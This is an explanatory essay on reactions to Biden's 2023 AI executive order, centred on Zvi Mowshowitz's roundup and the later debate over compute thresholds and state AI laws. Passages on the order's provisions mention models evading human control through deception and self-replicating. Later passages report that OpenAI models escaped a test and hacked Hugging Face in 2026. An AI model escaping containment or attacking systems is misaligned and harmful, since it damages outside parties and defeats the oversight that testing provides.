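# Zvi Mowshowitz's collection of reactions to Biden's AI executive order, and his replies

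## What the order required and how Mowshowitz collected the reactions

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the central piece of his administration's policy on artificial intelligence, on 30 October 2023. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, based on powers that Congress has already granted. A later president can withdraw it, as President Trump did with this one on 20 January 2025, according to the notes in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. The order set off a loud argument in its first few days, much of it on Twitter. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz collected much of that argument in a post and answered it piece by piece.

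Mowshowitz writes *Don't Worry About the Vase*, a newsletter with a long weekly post on AI in which he quotes the week's news, papers and disputes and replies to them. He is a commentator, and says himself that he is no lawyer. Earlier in 2023 he had analysed the Future of Life Institute's open letter, which called for a pause in training the largest AI models, and the Futurati Podcast then interviewed him for an episode called *Should we halt progress in AI?*

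He also thinks advanced AI may well kill everyone. This worry is usually called existential risk, a term that covers human extinction and comparable permanent catastrophes. In his view, companies are racing to build systems more capable than people, and nobody yet knows how to make such systems reliably pursue goals compatible with human survival. Even if someone solved that problem, he thinks, many rival groups would each have such a system and be under pressure to use it. He therefore regards a sufficiently capable model as dangerous from the moment it exists, whatever its intended use, and wants governments to have the power to slow or stop its training. He judged the order by this standard.

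His first post, *On the Executive Order*, is his own reading of the document. He spent Halloween on it and calls that day "yesterday", which dates the post to 1 November 2023. The second, *Reactions to the Executive Order*, collects the reactions. It refers back to the first and came out the same day or very soon after, since his weekly post for that week links to both.

### The provisions

The official text, the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), is a little under 20,000 words long and consists mostly of instructions from the president to his own departments. It gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body, 270 days to write guidelines for testing AI systems, and the Treasury 150 days to publish a report on how financial institutions should manage AI-related cyber risks. Other sections set tasks on immigration, discrimination,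 privacy, health care, schools and the government's own use of AI. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, classifies the order as applying mainly to the government rather than the private sector.

Section 4.2 is the main exception. In it, Biden invoked the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct industry and demand information from it for national defense. He gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, a "potential dual-use foundation model", and from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster.

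A dual-use foundation model, as the order defines it, is an AI model with these features:

- It learns from broad data, generally by self-supervision, meaning that it predicts parts of the data from other parts without human labels.
- It has at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model (also called weights).
- It works across a wide range of contexts.
- It performs well, or could easily be made to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

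The order's examples of such tasks are making it substantially easier for non-experts to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out powerful automated cyber attacks, and evading human control through deception. A model fits the definition even if its developer has added safeguards against these uses.

Much of that is hard to judge before a model exists. Biden left the Commerce Department to set the technical conditions for reporting and revise them regularly. In the interim, he set computing thresholds above which companies had to report. The threshold for models was based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training.

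| What triggered the duty | Interim threshold | What the government had to receive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A model | More than 10^26 operations in training | Current and planned training, and its security; who holds the weights, and their security; results of safety tests and steps taken in response |
| A model using mainly biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations in training | The same |
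| A computing cluster | A theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, from machines in one data centre with links of over 100 gigabits per second | Its existence, location and total computing power |

The safety tests are red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail or misbehave. NIST was to write guidance on them. Until it did, companies had to hand over the results of any tests they had run for certain dangers, including help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, and self-replication. The wording covers testing that a company "has conducted", so a company that had run no such tests would have had no results to report.

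A cluster exactly at its threshold performs 10^20 operations per second at full capacity, so it would reach the model threshold of 10^26 operations in 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days. (George Mathew, whose post Mowshowitz quotes, rounded this to 12.) Real training runs achieve only part of a cluster's theoretical maximum, and at 40 percent the same job would take 29 days. The biological threshold is a thousand times lower, so the same cluster at full capacity would pass it in under 17 minutes.

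A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so the estimate for its training is roughly 3.15 × 10^23 operations. The general threshold is more than 300 times higher. OpenAI had published no figure for GPT-4, its best model when Biden signed the order, but Nabeel Qureshi, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, guessed 10^25 and perhaps 10^26.

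The cluster figure is harder to convert into a number of chips, because the order does not specify the numerical precision of the operations it counts. Lennart Heim, who studies computing and AI policy, put the threshold at about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Suhail Doshi, the founder of the image-generation company Playground AI, gave the same number for 16-bit arithmetic and 1.5 million for 32-bit. On either count, very few organisations could have owned such a cluster in 2023.

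The order mostly required reports, but it also told agencies to start making rules. Sections 4.2(c) and (d) directed Commerce to propose regulations for American cloud companies. The companies would have to tell the government when a foreign customer used their machines to train a large model with potential for cyber attacks, and make their foreign resellers verify customers' identities. Section 4.3 told Homeland Security to work AI risk guidance into its safety guidelines for critical infrastructure. Within 240 days of that work, the White House was to coordinate steps to make all or suitable parts of those guidelines mandatory. None of these rules bound anyone on the day Biden signed the order.

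### Mowshowitz's own reading

Mowshowitz wrote that the order "mostly demands a lot of reports, almost entirely from within the government." A company that crosses the compute threshold must describe what it is doing and what precautions it is taking, and can then do what it wants. The only other substantive actions he found were easier immigration for skilled AI workers and safeguards on the supply of synthetic biological material. He called the safeguards the closest thing to a restriction in the text and warmly supported them.

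This summary is accurate about AI developers but incomplete on critical infrastructure. Mowshowitz describes section 4.3 as agencies preparing reports and then acting on them, and doesn't mention the clause about mandatory guidelines. He does cover the cloud provisions, comparing them to banks' "know your customer" checks.

Mowshowitz thought the thresholds were well chosen, though one of his readers on the forum LessWrong immediately disagreed. He argued that lower thresholds would have looked unreasonable and provoked more resistance, while higher ones would have had too little effect. He also liked the definition of a dual-use foundation model, except for its requirement of "tens of billions" of parameters, which he read as at least 20 billion. He expected that a 13-billion-parameter model might one day be dangerous enough to qualify, and wondered how many 19-billion-parameter models companies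 would now build.

Mowshowitz called the order's definition of AI "terrible". The definition comes from an existing statute and covers a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by humans, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. He thought it was too narrow because a system that generates its own objectives might not qualify, and he was unsure whether the image generator DALL-E would. He also thought it was too broad, and asked whether it covered an automated toilet flusher. He had GPT-4 write a replacement, which he rated higher than the official version.

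The complaint is fair. An overly broad definition does little harm in section 4.2, because simple devices come nowhere near 10^26 operations. It matters more in the sections that tell agencies to address "AI" in hiring, housing or health care. An overly narrow definition is the bigger worry for someone with his concerns, because a model must count as AI before it can count as a dual-use foundation model.

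Mowshowitz valued the order most for what it might lead to. He listed requirements that could grow out of the reports, such as safety measures for training and releasing large models, limits on foreign access to computing power, and watermarks on AI output. He wrote that people who feared existential risk or wanted the government to regulate AI within a few years should prefer the order to no order, while those who wanted no regulation should be sorry to see it. He regretted that the statement of purpose mentions threats to national security but not existential risk, although the clauses on evading human control and on self-replication come close to the subject. He concluded that he was happy with the order.

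### How he built the roundup

The roundup runs from mild reactions to furious ones. Mowshowitz begins with responses to the White House fact sheet, a summary of the order, and moves on to responses to the full text. A long part headed "Reactions in Horror" follows. He says he included everyone there who came to his attention through his normal channels, for completeness and fairness. These were mostly Twitter posts, plus some columns and newsletters. The collection is a sample of what one well-connected reader saw in a few days, heavy on technology founders, AI researchers and policy analysts. It covers the arguments in circulation well but is poor evidence of how many people held them.

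In its fact sheet, the White House said that developers of any foundation model posing a serious risk "must share the results of all red-team safety tests", but it left out the full text's compute thresholds, which Mowshowitz considered the most important thing in the order. Someone who had read only the fact sheet could reasonably think the requirement covered far more companies than it did. Matthew Barnett at first thought the order neglected the issues that mattered, but changed his mind after reading the full text. Neil Chilson had expected a number of new government agencies. Mowshowitz suspected that some of the angrier posts also came from people who wrote before they knew what was in the order.

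Mowshowitz describes the reaction of people worried about AI as measured, amounting to "cautious optimism". Samuel Hammond, for instance, was pleasantly surprised that the administration had kept a compute threshold and called it the light-touch approach. Mowshowitz also places Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write the newsletter *AI Snake Oil*, among the measured voices. They focused instead on open models, whose weights anyone can download and modify, and thought the order was, on balance, good news for openness.

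Mowshowitz describes the reaction of the unworried as sometimes measured and often "unhinged". He mainly means the accelerationists, or "e/acc", who want AI developed as fast as possible with little or no restriction. Kevin Fisher called the order a plan by OpenAI and a few others for giant corporations to own AI outright. David Johnston said the government had limited how much mathematics Americans may do. Doshi offered at least $100,000 towards a lawsuit. There was alarm outside Mowshowitz's feed too. Wolfe (2023) opened her account of the order in *Safety First*, a column in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, with "Regulation comes for us all".

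Mowshowitz has more sympathy for these people than his language suggests. Their underlying fear is of a regulatory ratchet, in which rules grow stricter and broader over time and seldom loosen. He agrees that this happens often and does great damage, citing American environmental review and research ethics boards. He says he would gladly join them on almost any other issue, but he objects that they chose the one technology he thinks could kill everybody.

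Mowshowitz's sorting of the reactions is sometimes unfair. He lists Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, among the horrified, but Ng wrote that he would welcome good regulation and that the order was not currently stifling startups. Ng wanted application-layer regulation, meaning rules on particular uses of AI, such as medicine or driving, instead of on the training of models. Mowshowitz grants that Ng correctly identified where the danger in the order lay. The word "unhinged" was also used by someone who was not worried. Jack, of the image-generation company Midjourney, applied it to the e/acc response, and Mowshowitz said this was exactly right.

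Mowshowitz also let some factual errors stand. David Vorick gives the lower threshold as 10^23 integer operations, but that figure applies to models using mainly biological data. In a long critique, a writer named Varun equates 10^26 operations with "0.1 exaflops". One of Mowshowitz's readers pointed out that this is wrong by a factor of a billion, since "exa" stands for 10^18 and 0.1 exa-operations is therefore 10^17. A single H100 chip performs roughly 10^15 operations per second and would reach 10^17 in under two minutes, so a threshold at that level would have caught almost everyone.

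### What the next two weekly posts added

In his weekly post for the same week, Mowshowitz discussed Stratechery's *Attenuating Innovation (AI)*, a hostile essay by the technology analyst Ben Thompson. He mentioned that he had expanded the roundup to cover it, so the current version is slightly later than the one first published. He also quoted Aravind Srinivas, the head of the AI search company Perplexity, who complained of wasting time explaining compute arithmetic to officials "instead of actually building AGI" (AI as generally capable as a person). Mowshowitz welcomed the candour because he thought the provisions were meant to slow that project.

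A week later he answered an open letter against parts of the order. The signatories, who included the investor Marc Andreessen, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the economist Tyler Cowen, objected to the order's definitions and its possible effect on open models. He agreed with them about the definition of AI. On dual-use foundation models, he asked which of the listed dangers they thought a small company should be free to create without telling anyone. He also called the letter a vast improvement on the first reactions, which suggests that some of the fury he had recorded was only an initial reaction.

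In the same post he sorted objections to the order into three kinds. The first is that regulation will strangle AI as it has strangled other industries, the second is that rules are premature while the technology is still taking shape, and the third is that the whole effort is regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to protect themselves from competitors. He considered the first two reasonable and said the third had never made much sense to him.

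## Whether the order was too weak and where the reporting threshold should sit

In *First take on the White House Executive Order on AI*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the order a great start but worried that it would fall short. He was working from the fact sheet, before the White House released the full text. As he understood it, a company could release a clearly risky product as long as it told the government about the risks. He wanted something closer to the approval process for new drugs, which he had already recommended to the Senate. The Food and Drug Administration looks for evidence that a drug's benefits outweigh its risks before a company can sell it, and Marcus wanted independent scientists to review AI products in a similar way.

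He was right about the order, because section 4.2 gave the government reports but no power to stop a release. The full text answered some of his other questions. He had asked whether the rule applied only to defence purchases, and it applied to private developers in general. He had also asked who would decide which models posed a serious risk, and for the time being the order used the compute threshold. Marcus passed on a further objection from the engineer Missy Cummings, who pointed out that many driverless-car systems do not rely on foundation models. Section 4.2 did not cover those systems, because their models are far too small to reach 10^26 operations.

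Mowshowitz wrote that "a good start that doesn't go far enough" seemed exactly right from Marcus's perspective, and he didn't argue with it. His own position was similar. When the critic Varun complained that the order treated large models as guilty until proven innocent, Mowshowitz called this pure fiction as a description of the order but said he hoped it would be the law within a few years. He was more content than Marcus partly because he expected less of an executive order. For instance, he remarked that requiring watermarks was presumably beyond its scope.

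Matthew Barnett dropped his early doubts after reading the full text, probably because he found the compute threshold there. Mowshowitz records the change of mind without comment.

Damek Davis, who works on the mathematics of optimisation, objected that the order did not require companies to disclose their training data. He argued that developing safe AI requires knowing what a model was trained on, and asked why AI safety organisations weren't campaigning for disclosure. Mowshowitz agreed that the requirement was missing, and could not recall the idea coming up even in the reports Biden had requested. He added that the order also lacked liability and licensing. He did not answer the question about safety organisations, though elsewhere in the roundup he called transparency about data "a nice to have". That understates Davis's argument, because training data affects which dangerous tasks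 a model can help with, and the government cannot work out what the data was from a figure for training compute.

Katie Link, of the AI company Hugging Face, welcomed the tighter security for synthetic biological material but doubted that the guidelines on open models and datasets would do much against bioweapons. She thought the hardest part of making a bioweapon is the laboratory work, which is slow, expensive and unpredictable. She also feared that the rules would hold back legitimate research. Mowshowitz answered only the point about research, saying that the precautions were worth the burden and that registering a biological model would hardly matter.

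A reader of Mowshowitz's first post worried that AI companies could now tell legislators they were already regulated. Mowshowitz had raised nearly the same concern in the post, writing that the order might "be confused for actually doing something and crowd out other action." He listed this among the reasonable worries and didn't argue against it. Later events only weakly support it. California's legislature passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, while the order was still in force, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

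### Why others welcomed it

Helen Toner, a policy researcher who then sat on OpenAI's board, listed many things she liked in the fact sheet. Vivek Chilukuri called the order the administration's "strongest effort yet to lead by example" and noted that other countries had spent years getting ahead of the United States on AI policy. He worried about execution because federal agencies had an acute shortage of AI expertise, which even businesses struggled to hire.

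Samuel Hammond favored a compute threshold. He argued that new abilities appear in general-purpose models in ways that are hard to predict, so the government cannot regulate them one use at a time, whereas a threshold picks out the few laboratories that need special oversight and leaves everyone else alone. He added that no company had yet trained a model with 10^26 operations and that, based on a forecast from the prediction site Metaculus, none might do so until after 2025. Mowshowitz strongly agreed with using a compute threshold and wrote that he knew of no viable alternative.

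A commenter on the roundup suggested that the order mattered mainly for its vocabulary. The commenter wrote that passing a new fire-safety standard for restaurants is fairly easy when the law already has a concept of a restaurant and the government already tracks them. Biden had now put "model weights" and training compute into an official document, and later rules could build on those terms.

Later American laws did build on them, but mostly by requiring more disclosure. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes laws in California, New York and Illinois that centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Its case for this approach is that AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that under California's law, SB 53, companies design their own safety practices and disclose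 the evidence behind them, and government bodies have the power to check those claims. This checking goes beyond anything in section 4.2, but it falls well short of requiring approval before release.

Even some of the companies now want stronger rules. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but asked California to strengthen it after its own models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has circulated a draft federal bill that would let the government block a release, but only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). The bill would put the burden of proof on the government, whereas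 Marcus's plan would put it on the company.

### How low the threshold could have gone in 2023

The LessWrong reader who called the threshold unreasonably high argued that telling the government about a training run and its safety measures takes little effort and gives the government a chance to follow what is happening and prepare for it. The reader thought that 10^26 operations had a real chance of producing AI capable of causing extinction within three to five years, but said the case for a lower figure didn't depend on this. The reader also didn't expect much public sympathy for companies that admitted their technology could cause extinction and still refused to tell the government about it.

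The reader also wrote, incorrectly, that very few companies were training models with more than 10^20 operations. A single H100 chip can perform that many in about 28 hours, and training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 3,000 times as many. A reporting threshold of 10^20 operations would have covered university groups and hobbyists.

Mowshowitz replied that if the rule had immediately affected anyone besides the major labs, the reaction would have been quite bad and the administration would have been very hard to persuade. He added that he might be wrong and that the government could change the threshold later. In his first post he had accepted a real risk that 10^26 was too high, and had written that any model above it that improved on its predecessors would pose a substantial existential risk. His defence of the threshold was therefore political, not a claim that models just below it were safe.

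The political argument succeeds against a threshold of 10^20, and probably against 10^23, which GPT-3 had already passed. It is weaker against 10^25, which is about 30 times the estimate for GPT-3 and the lower end of Nabeel Qureshi's guess for GPT-4, so a threshold there would probably have affected only a few of the largest developers in 2023. The European Union chose 10^25 in its AI Act the following year. The furious posts in the roundup don't show whether a lower threshold would have provoked a worse reaction. It might have, or people who were outraged by a threshold no known model had reached might have been just as outraged by any other.

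### Whether the figure should rise or fall

Andrew Ng and Jim Fan, a researcher at the chip company Nvidia, both objected that today's supercomputer is tomorrow's pocket watch. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed number of operations comes within reach of smaller and smaller developers, including companies with no staff to handle compliance. (Both wanted the government to regulate applications instead.)

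By a rough calculation, 10^26 operations would take about 69 million chip-hours on H100s running at 40 percent of full speed, and would cost roughly $140 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. If the price of computing halved every two years, the same run would still cost about $25 million after five years and would not fall to $1.4 million for more than 13. Ng and Fan were right that the threshold would get easier to reach, but small companies had plenty of time. Biden had also set it only as an interim figure.

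Mowshowitz granted that a fixed threshold would eventually apply to more and more systems, but he thought the report for an obviously safe one could be a line or two giving the compute, the data centre and the standard tests. He also thought it might not be safe to raise the threshold, and might even be necessary to lower it, because better algorithms and data would make 10^26 operations produce more intelligence, and therefore more danger, every year.

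The two predictions are compatible, because Ng and Fan were talking about the price of computing and Mowshowitz about what a developer can do with a given amount of it. If both trends continue, a fixed threshold will eventually cover harmless projects by small companies and miss dangerous models that use less compute.

So far the evidence favours Mowshowitz. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 had used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. These counts include the reinforcement learning that follows initial training, according to backslashN (2026) in the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform*. Three years after the order, one of the world's leading developers could therefore have released most of its new models without crossing Biden's threshold. Jared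 Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, though he still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that the word "most" means Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10^26 operations. He guesses that Fable 5.0 used 3 × 10^26. He also estimates that techniques introduced in 2026 make each operation worth about three of the older ones, so a new model at that level would need almost exactly 10^26. If he is right, the threshold would still have covered the best models in 2026, but only narrowly.

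Legislators had meanwhile copied the number.

| Rule or proposal | Training compute above which it applies | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biden's order, 2023 | 10^26 operations | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10^25, as a presumption that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" | In force |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | 10^26, and over $100 million in computing costs | Newsom vetoed it |
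| California's SB 53, 2025 | 10^26 | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025 | 10^26, and over $100 million in computing costs | The governor signed it in December 2025, with agreed amendments |
| Anthropic's recommendation, since June 2026 | 10^25, for large developers | Proposal |

The hack of Hugging Face exposed the weakness of the higher threshold, 10^26 operations. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, blames the omission on reliance on 10^26, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. A lower threshold might not have been enough, because SB 53 also limits reportable events mostly to those involving death, injury or a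 risk of catastrophe. Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told Pho that Newsom should have signed SB 1047. But that bill also used 10^26, so if McCandlish is right, it could have missed the same model.

McCandlish expects a threshold of 10^25 to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently, and he considers that reasonable. Anthropic's restriction to large developers also addresses much of what worried Ng. A company-size test can exempt small companies however cheap computing becomes, so legislators are free to lower the compute threshold.

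The trader Agustin Lebron predicted in 2023 that the reporting threshold would push researchers to get more from less data and computing. Mowshowitz could not see why a reporting rule would change anyone's behaviour. Researchers did make those efficiency gains, but competition and the price of chips are enough to explain them, and the federal rule was gone by early 2025.

Training that needs less compute also weakens the order's separate threshold for computing clusters. A cluster with half the reportable capacity, running at 40 percent efficiency, would complete 10^26 operations in 58 days and 10^25 in about six. backslashN concluded that proposed international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters would be weakened too. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities need.

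Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has now proposed an alternative to counting operations. He wants companies to agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Unlike a count of operations, this measure reflects algorithmic improvements. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, because it doesn't capture what a model learns from reinforcement learning and companies could easily game it. McCandlish wants regulators to look at what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of a training run.

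## Whether reporting rules would grow into control or favour the largest companies

Most of the angrier people in the roundup were less concerned with where Biden had set the threshold than with what would follow once the government was collecting reports. Nabeel Qureshi said regulations usually start out reasonable and then only tighten, and gave the example of the ethics boards that approve research on people. Paul Graham, a co-founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator, added that because computing power grows exponentially, the government was moving at an exponential rate towards regulating private individuals' computing.

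Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics, was sarcastic about the defence that the order only required reports. He wrote that surely no law of that kind had ever grown into a huge waste of time. He didn't name one, but the National Environmental Policy Act, which Mowshowitz considers harmful, is a good example. It requires agencies to write a "detailed statement" of environmental effects before major projects, and those statements can now run to hundreds of pages and take years.

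Mowshowitz calls the slippery-slope argument "usually valid" and the correct reason to worry about the order. He also grants that someone can sensibly oppose a rule that is beneficial as written if they expect it to become harmful. But he doesn't expect that here, and he complains that the critics' only alternative is to do nothing indefinitely. In a February 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*, he said that anyone who could afford 10^26 operations could afford to write a memo.

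The defence that a rule "only asks for reports" is generally poor, as the environmental law shows, but it is stronger for this order. Environmental review became so expensive largely because projects have to wait for their reports and opponents can sue over a bad one. Under section 4.2, a company could keep training while it reported, and the order includes the standard clause that it creates no rights anyone can enforce in court.

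Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, expected agencies to gradually turn voluntary guidelines into a back-door regulatory regime, helped by Congress's failure to legislate. In *White House Executive Order Threatens to Put AI in a Regulatory Cage*, he warned of layers of "bureaucratic permission slips" before anyone could launch a new product. Mowshowitz replied that a reaction isn't informative if someone has it to every proposed rule. That is a reason to discount Thierer's alarm, but it doesn't address his argument that voluntary guidelines would turn into regulation. The clause in section 4.3 on mandatory guidelines for critical infrastructure was an example of that shift.

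James Broughel made a weaker case in a *Forbes* column, also published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute as *Biden's New AI Executive Order Is Regulation Run Amok*. He accused Biden of a "Ready! Fire! Aim!" mentality and of imposing overly prescriptive rules. Mowshowitz asked where these rules were, and said the order was all ready and aim, with no fire. He shared Broughel's worry that companies might run fewer safety tests if they had to report the results, but he thought a company with no tests to report would look bad, which would push it to run more.

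### Mowshowitz wants what the critics fear

Mowshowitz told Graham that the order was indeed partly groundwork for regulating computing power. He considers such regulation the only proposal that could plausibly delay human-level AI until it is safe. When Varun complained of a "compliance regime", he answered that it was only a report, then added, "But I certainly hope it leads to this!" He expects governments will eventually have to impose costly safety requirements or outright bans, and writes that "the ability to interfere with AI capabilities is the point." In the interview he said that reporting establishes a right to know and, by implication, a right to intervene.

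Mowshowitz is right when he tells critics that the order only requires reports. But like them, he sees the reports as a first step towards binding limits, and he hopes those limits follow. He thinks a pile of pointless requirements is unlikely, and would oppose one. A supportive LessWrong reader of his first post also guessed that the reporting threshold was a precursor to stricter rules, and was fine with that.

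Some readers told him that early resistance was therefore rational. One commenter on Mowshowitz's newsletter argued that opponents should ignore the "it's just reports" defence and start a huge political fight immediately, before the requirements grew. The commenter pointed out that people who fear extinction also object to dangerous systems before they exist. Another reader called expansion of the requirements "a guarantee". On LessWrong, a commenter called the horrified reactions "commendably wise", given what accelerationists believe.

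Mowshowitz is in a poor position to reject this argument, because in the interview he wanted governments to prepare a "pause button" for AI long before they needed it, on the grounds that in a crisis they use whatever plans are ready. If preparation matters that much, people who would hate the result have good reason to oppose the preparation. They still had no excuse for claiming that Biden had already limited mathematics. Mowshowitz asks what such people will say when a real wolf arrives, and exaggerating now does make later warnings less believable.

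### What happened to the ratchet

The federal reporting rule didn't grow steadily, because Trump revoked the order after less than 15 months. Jeff Garzik, a software developer who criticized the order, compared it to the 1990s controls that allowed only weak encryption to leave the United States. The government dropped most of those controls around 2000, after years of resistance from companies and civil-liberties groups. This is evidence that government controls don't always tighten over time and that resistance can loosen them.

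The government did tighten controls somewhat in January 2025, days before Biden left office, when the Commerce Department used the same figure of 10^26 operations in an export rule. Companies would have needed licences to send the weights of closed models above that level to many countries. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May.

In June 2026 Trump signed his own order on testing frontier models before release. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points to a clause ruling out mandatory licensing, but argues that the same section creates a government benchmark for recognising dangerous models, which a mandatory system would need. According to *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier*, Neil Chilson welcomed the clause and was also glad that the government's preview period had shrunk from up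 to 90 days to up to 30.

Transformer's *Trump's AI executive order was inevitable* attributes the change of course to models becoming capable enough to force a national security response. If so, federal oversight came back because the danger had grown, not because an agency was expanding its paperwork out of habit, which is what Qureshi feared.

*Biden's AI Executive Order Will Actually Decrease Regulation in the Long Run*, in International Policy Digest, made the opposite forecast, that a government with better information and more expertise would end up regulating less. Trump revoked the order before that forecast got a proper test.

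### Regulating uses instead of training

Andrew Ng, Jim Fan and Suhail Doshi all wanted regulation at the application layer, so Mowshowitz's complaint that critics offered only inaction isn't true of everyone he quoted. Fan would make AI products in areas such as health care and driving meet stringent requirements and even pass audits. To show the problem with counting operations, he described a cheap weapon made by downloading a program that detects objects in images, training a classifier to guess people's ethnicity, and mounting a gun on a robot dog. This would take fewer than 100 million parameters, about 1/200 of the order's minimum as Mowshowitz read it.

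Mowshowitz did not respond to the robot dog example. It shows that a compute threshold misses some dangerous machines, which is a reason to have other laws as well. He did point out that most of the order already dealt with particular uses, and that only section 4.2 and the parts around it targeted the models themselves.

His main reply was that a sufficiently capable model is dangerous before anyone assigns it a use. He thinks such a system could do catastrophic harm just by writing text that a person reads, so regulators would have no separate application to control. Anyone who considers such systems impossible or very distant can reject this. But the OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face in 2026 escaped from a test. They weren't part of a medical or driving product, so the rules Ng and Fan had in mind would not have covered them. The incident was nowhere near a catastrophe, but it showed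 that harm can come before a product exists.

He also argued that nobody can regulate the uses of an open model, because once its weights are public, people will modify it and do whatever it allows, even if told not to. This is convincing for individuals who want to cause harm, but much less so for businesses. A hospital or carmaker that builds on an open model is easy to find, and a regulator can inspect its product.

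The same distinction weakens his claim that policing uses requires more surveillance. He says the government would have to check every command given to every capable general model, whereas a rule on training only requires watching large concentrations of computing power. He exaggerates, because medical regulators approve products without watching each patient's treatment. He is right about someone running a downloaded model at home to design a weapon, because there is no seller to inspect. But as developers get strong models from smaller training runs, watching only the largest runs will miss more strong models.

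### Whether the order banned open models

Varun wrote that the order was "essentially banning fully open source models over 10B parameters". He reasoned that developers had to report how they protected their weights, and that a developer who publishes the weights isn't protecting them.

Almost every part of this is wrong. A 10-billion-parameter model was below the order's minimum size, and size alone did not trigger a report. By the usual rule of thumb, such a model would have needed about 1.7 quadrillion tokens of training data to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations. Meta used 2 trillion tokens, less than 1/800 as many, for Llama 2, a leading open model of the time. The largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, took about 8.4 × 10^23 operations, less than a hundredth of the threshold. Soumith Chintala, an AI engineer at Meta whom Mowshowitz quotes in his first post, also estimated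 the gap at about two orders of magnitude.

Varun's "0.1 exaflops", the billionfold error that one of Mowshowitz's readers caught, is also wrong if "exaflops" means a speed, in operations per second. A machine running at 0.1 exaflops, roughly 100 H100 chips, would take almost 32 years to perform 10^26 operations.

Even a developer above the threshold only had to describe how it protected its model weights. Mowshowitz said an email would be enough, even one saying that the developer had posted the weights for anyone to download.

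But Mowshowitz also said he would favour a ban if the order eventually led to one. He argued that releasing an open model means releasing every version that others can make from it with little compute, so a safety test should cover modifications using up to about 1 percent of the original training compute. If no open model above a certain level could pass, he thought nobody should release one. Varun misdescribed the order, but his description would have been fairly close to what Mowshowitz wanted.

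In Truth on the Market's *Biden's AI Executive Order Sees Dangers Around Every Virtual Corner* (2023), Kristian Stout asked why a programmer working from a garage would seriously pursue open-source development if the government might bring it under the order. He thought science would suffer too, including research on diagnosing brain tumours from scans. Mowshowitz's point about the email does little to answer Stout's concern, because the programmer is worried about future rules.

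Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor were more optimistic. In *What the executive order means for openness in AI*, they and Bommasani sorted the policies that might affect openness into six categories and found provisions from five of them in the order, but no licensing. They judged the order good news on paper, although much depended on how agencies carried it out. They also noted that no open project had come near the reporting threshold.

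Mowshowitz reasonably cited their verdict against people who saw the order as a prelude to tyranny, since they favour openness and had gone through the text systematically. But they were relieved that the order had no licensing, while he hopes for a law that treats capable models as dangerous until proven safe. They also wanted the government to help open models keep up with the leading companies, but he wrote that "we very much do not want open source AI models keeping up."

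Biden's officials ended up closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's position. Section 4.6 of the order only asked for opinions on open models. In July 2024, the Commerce Department agency that ran the consultation recommended that the government monitor the risks but not restrict open weights for now. The January 2025 export rule exempted open weights.

### Whether the largest companies would gain

Kevin Fisher, who saw the order as OpenAI's plan, feared it would lead to control over thought. He expected that within a few years people would conduct much of their inner dialogue through AI, so a company that decided what its model could discuss would in effect police their thinking. Mowshowitz found it odd that they had both read the same order. Fisher's worry about a few companies controlling such models is reasonable, but nothing in the order gave them that control.

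Marc Andreessen signed the open letter that Mowshowitz answered a week later. According to the letter, any requirement to prove models safe would leave the field to a handful of large companies. Mowshowitz replied that if this were true, there would be three choices: let only the large companies build such models, let anyone build them without proof of safety, or let nobody build them. If the models could cause a catastrophe, he would rule out letting anyone build them without proof. This is one of his better answers, because it holds even if safety rules do favour large companies.

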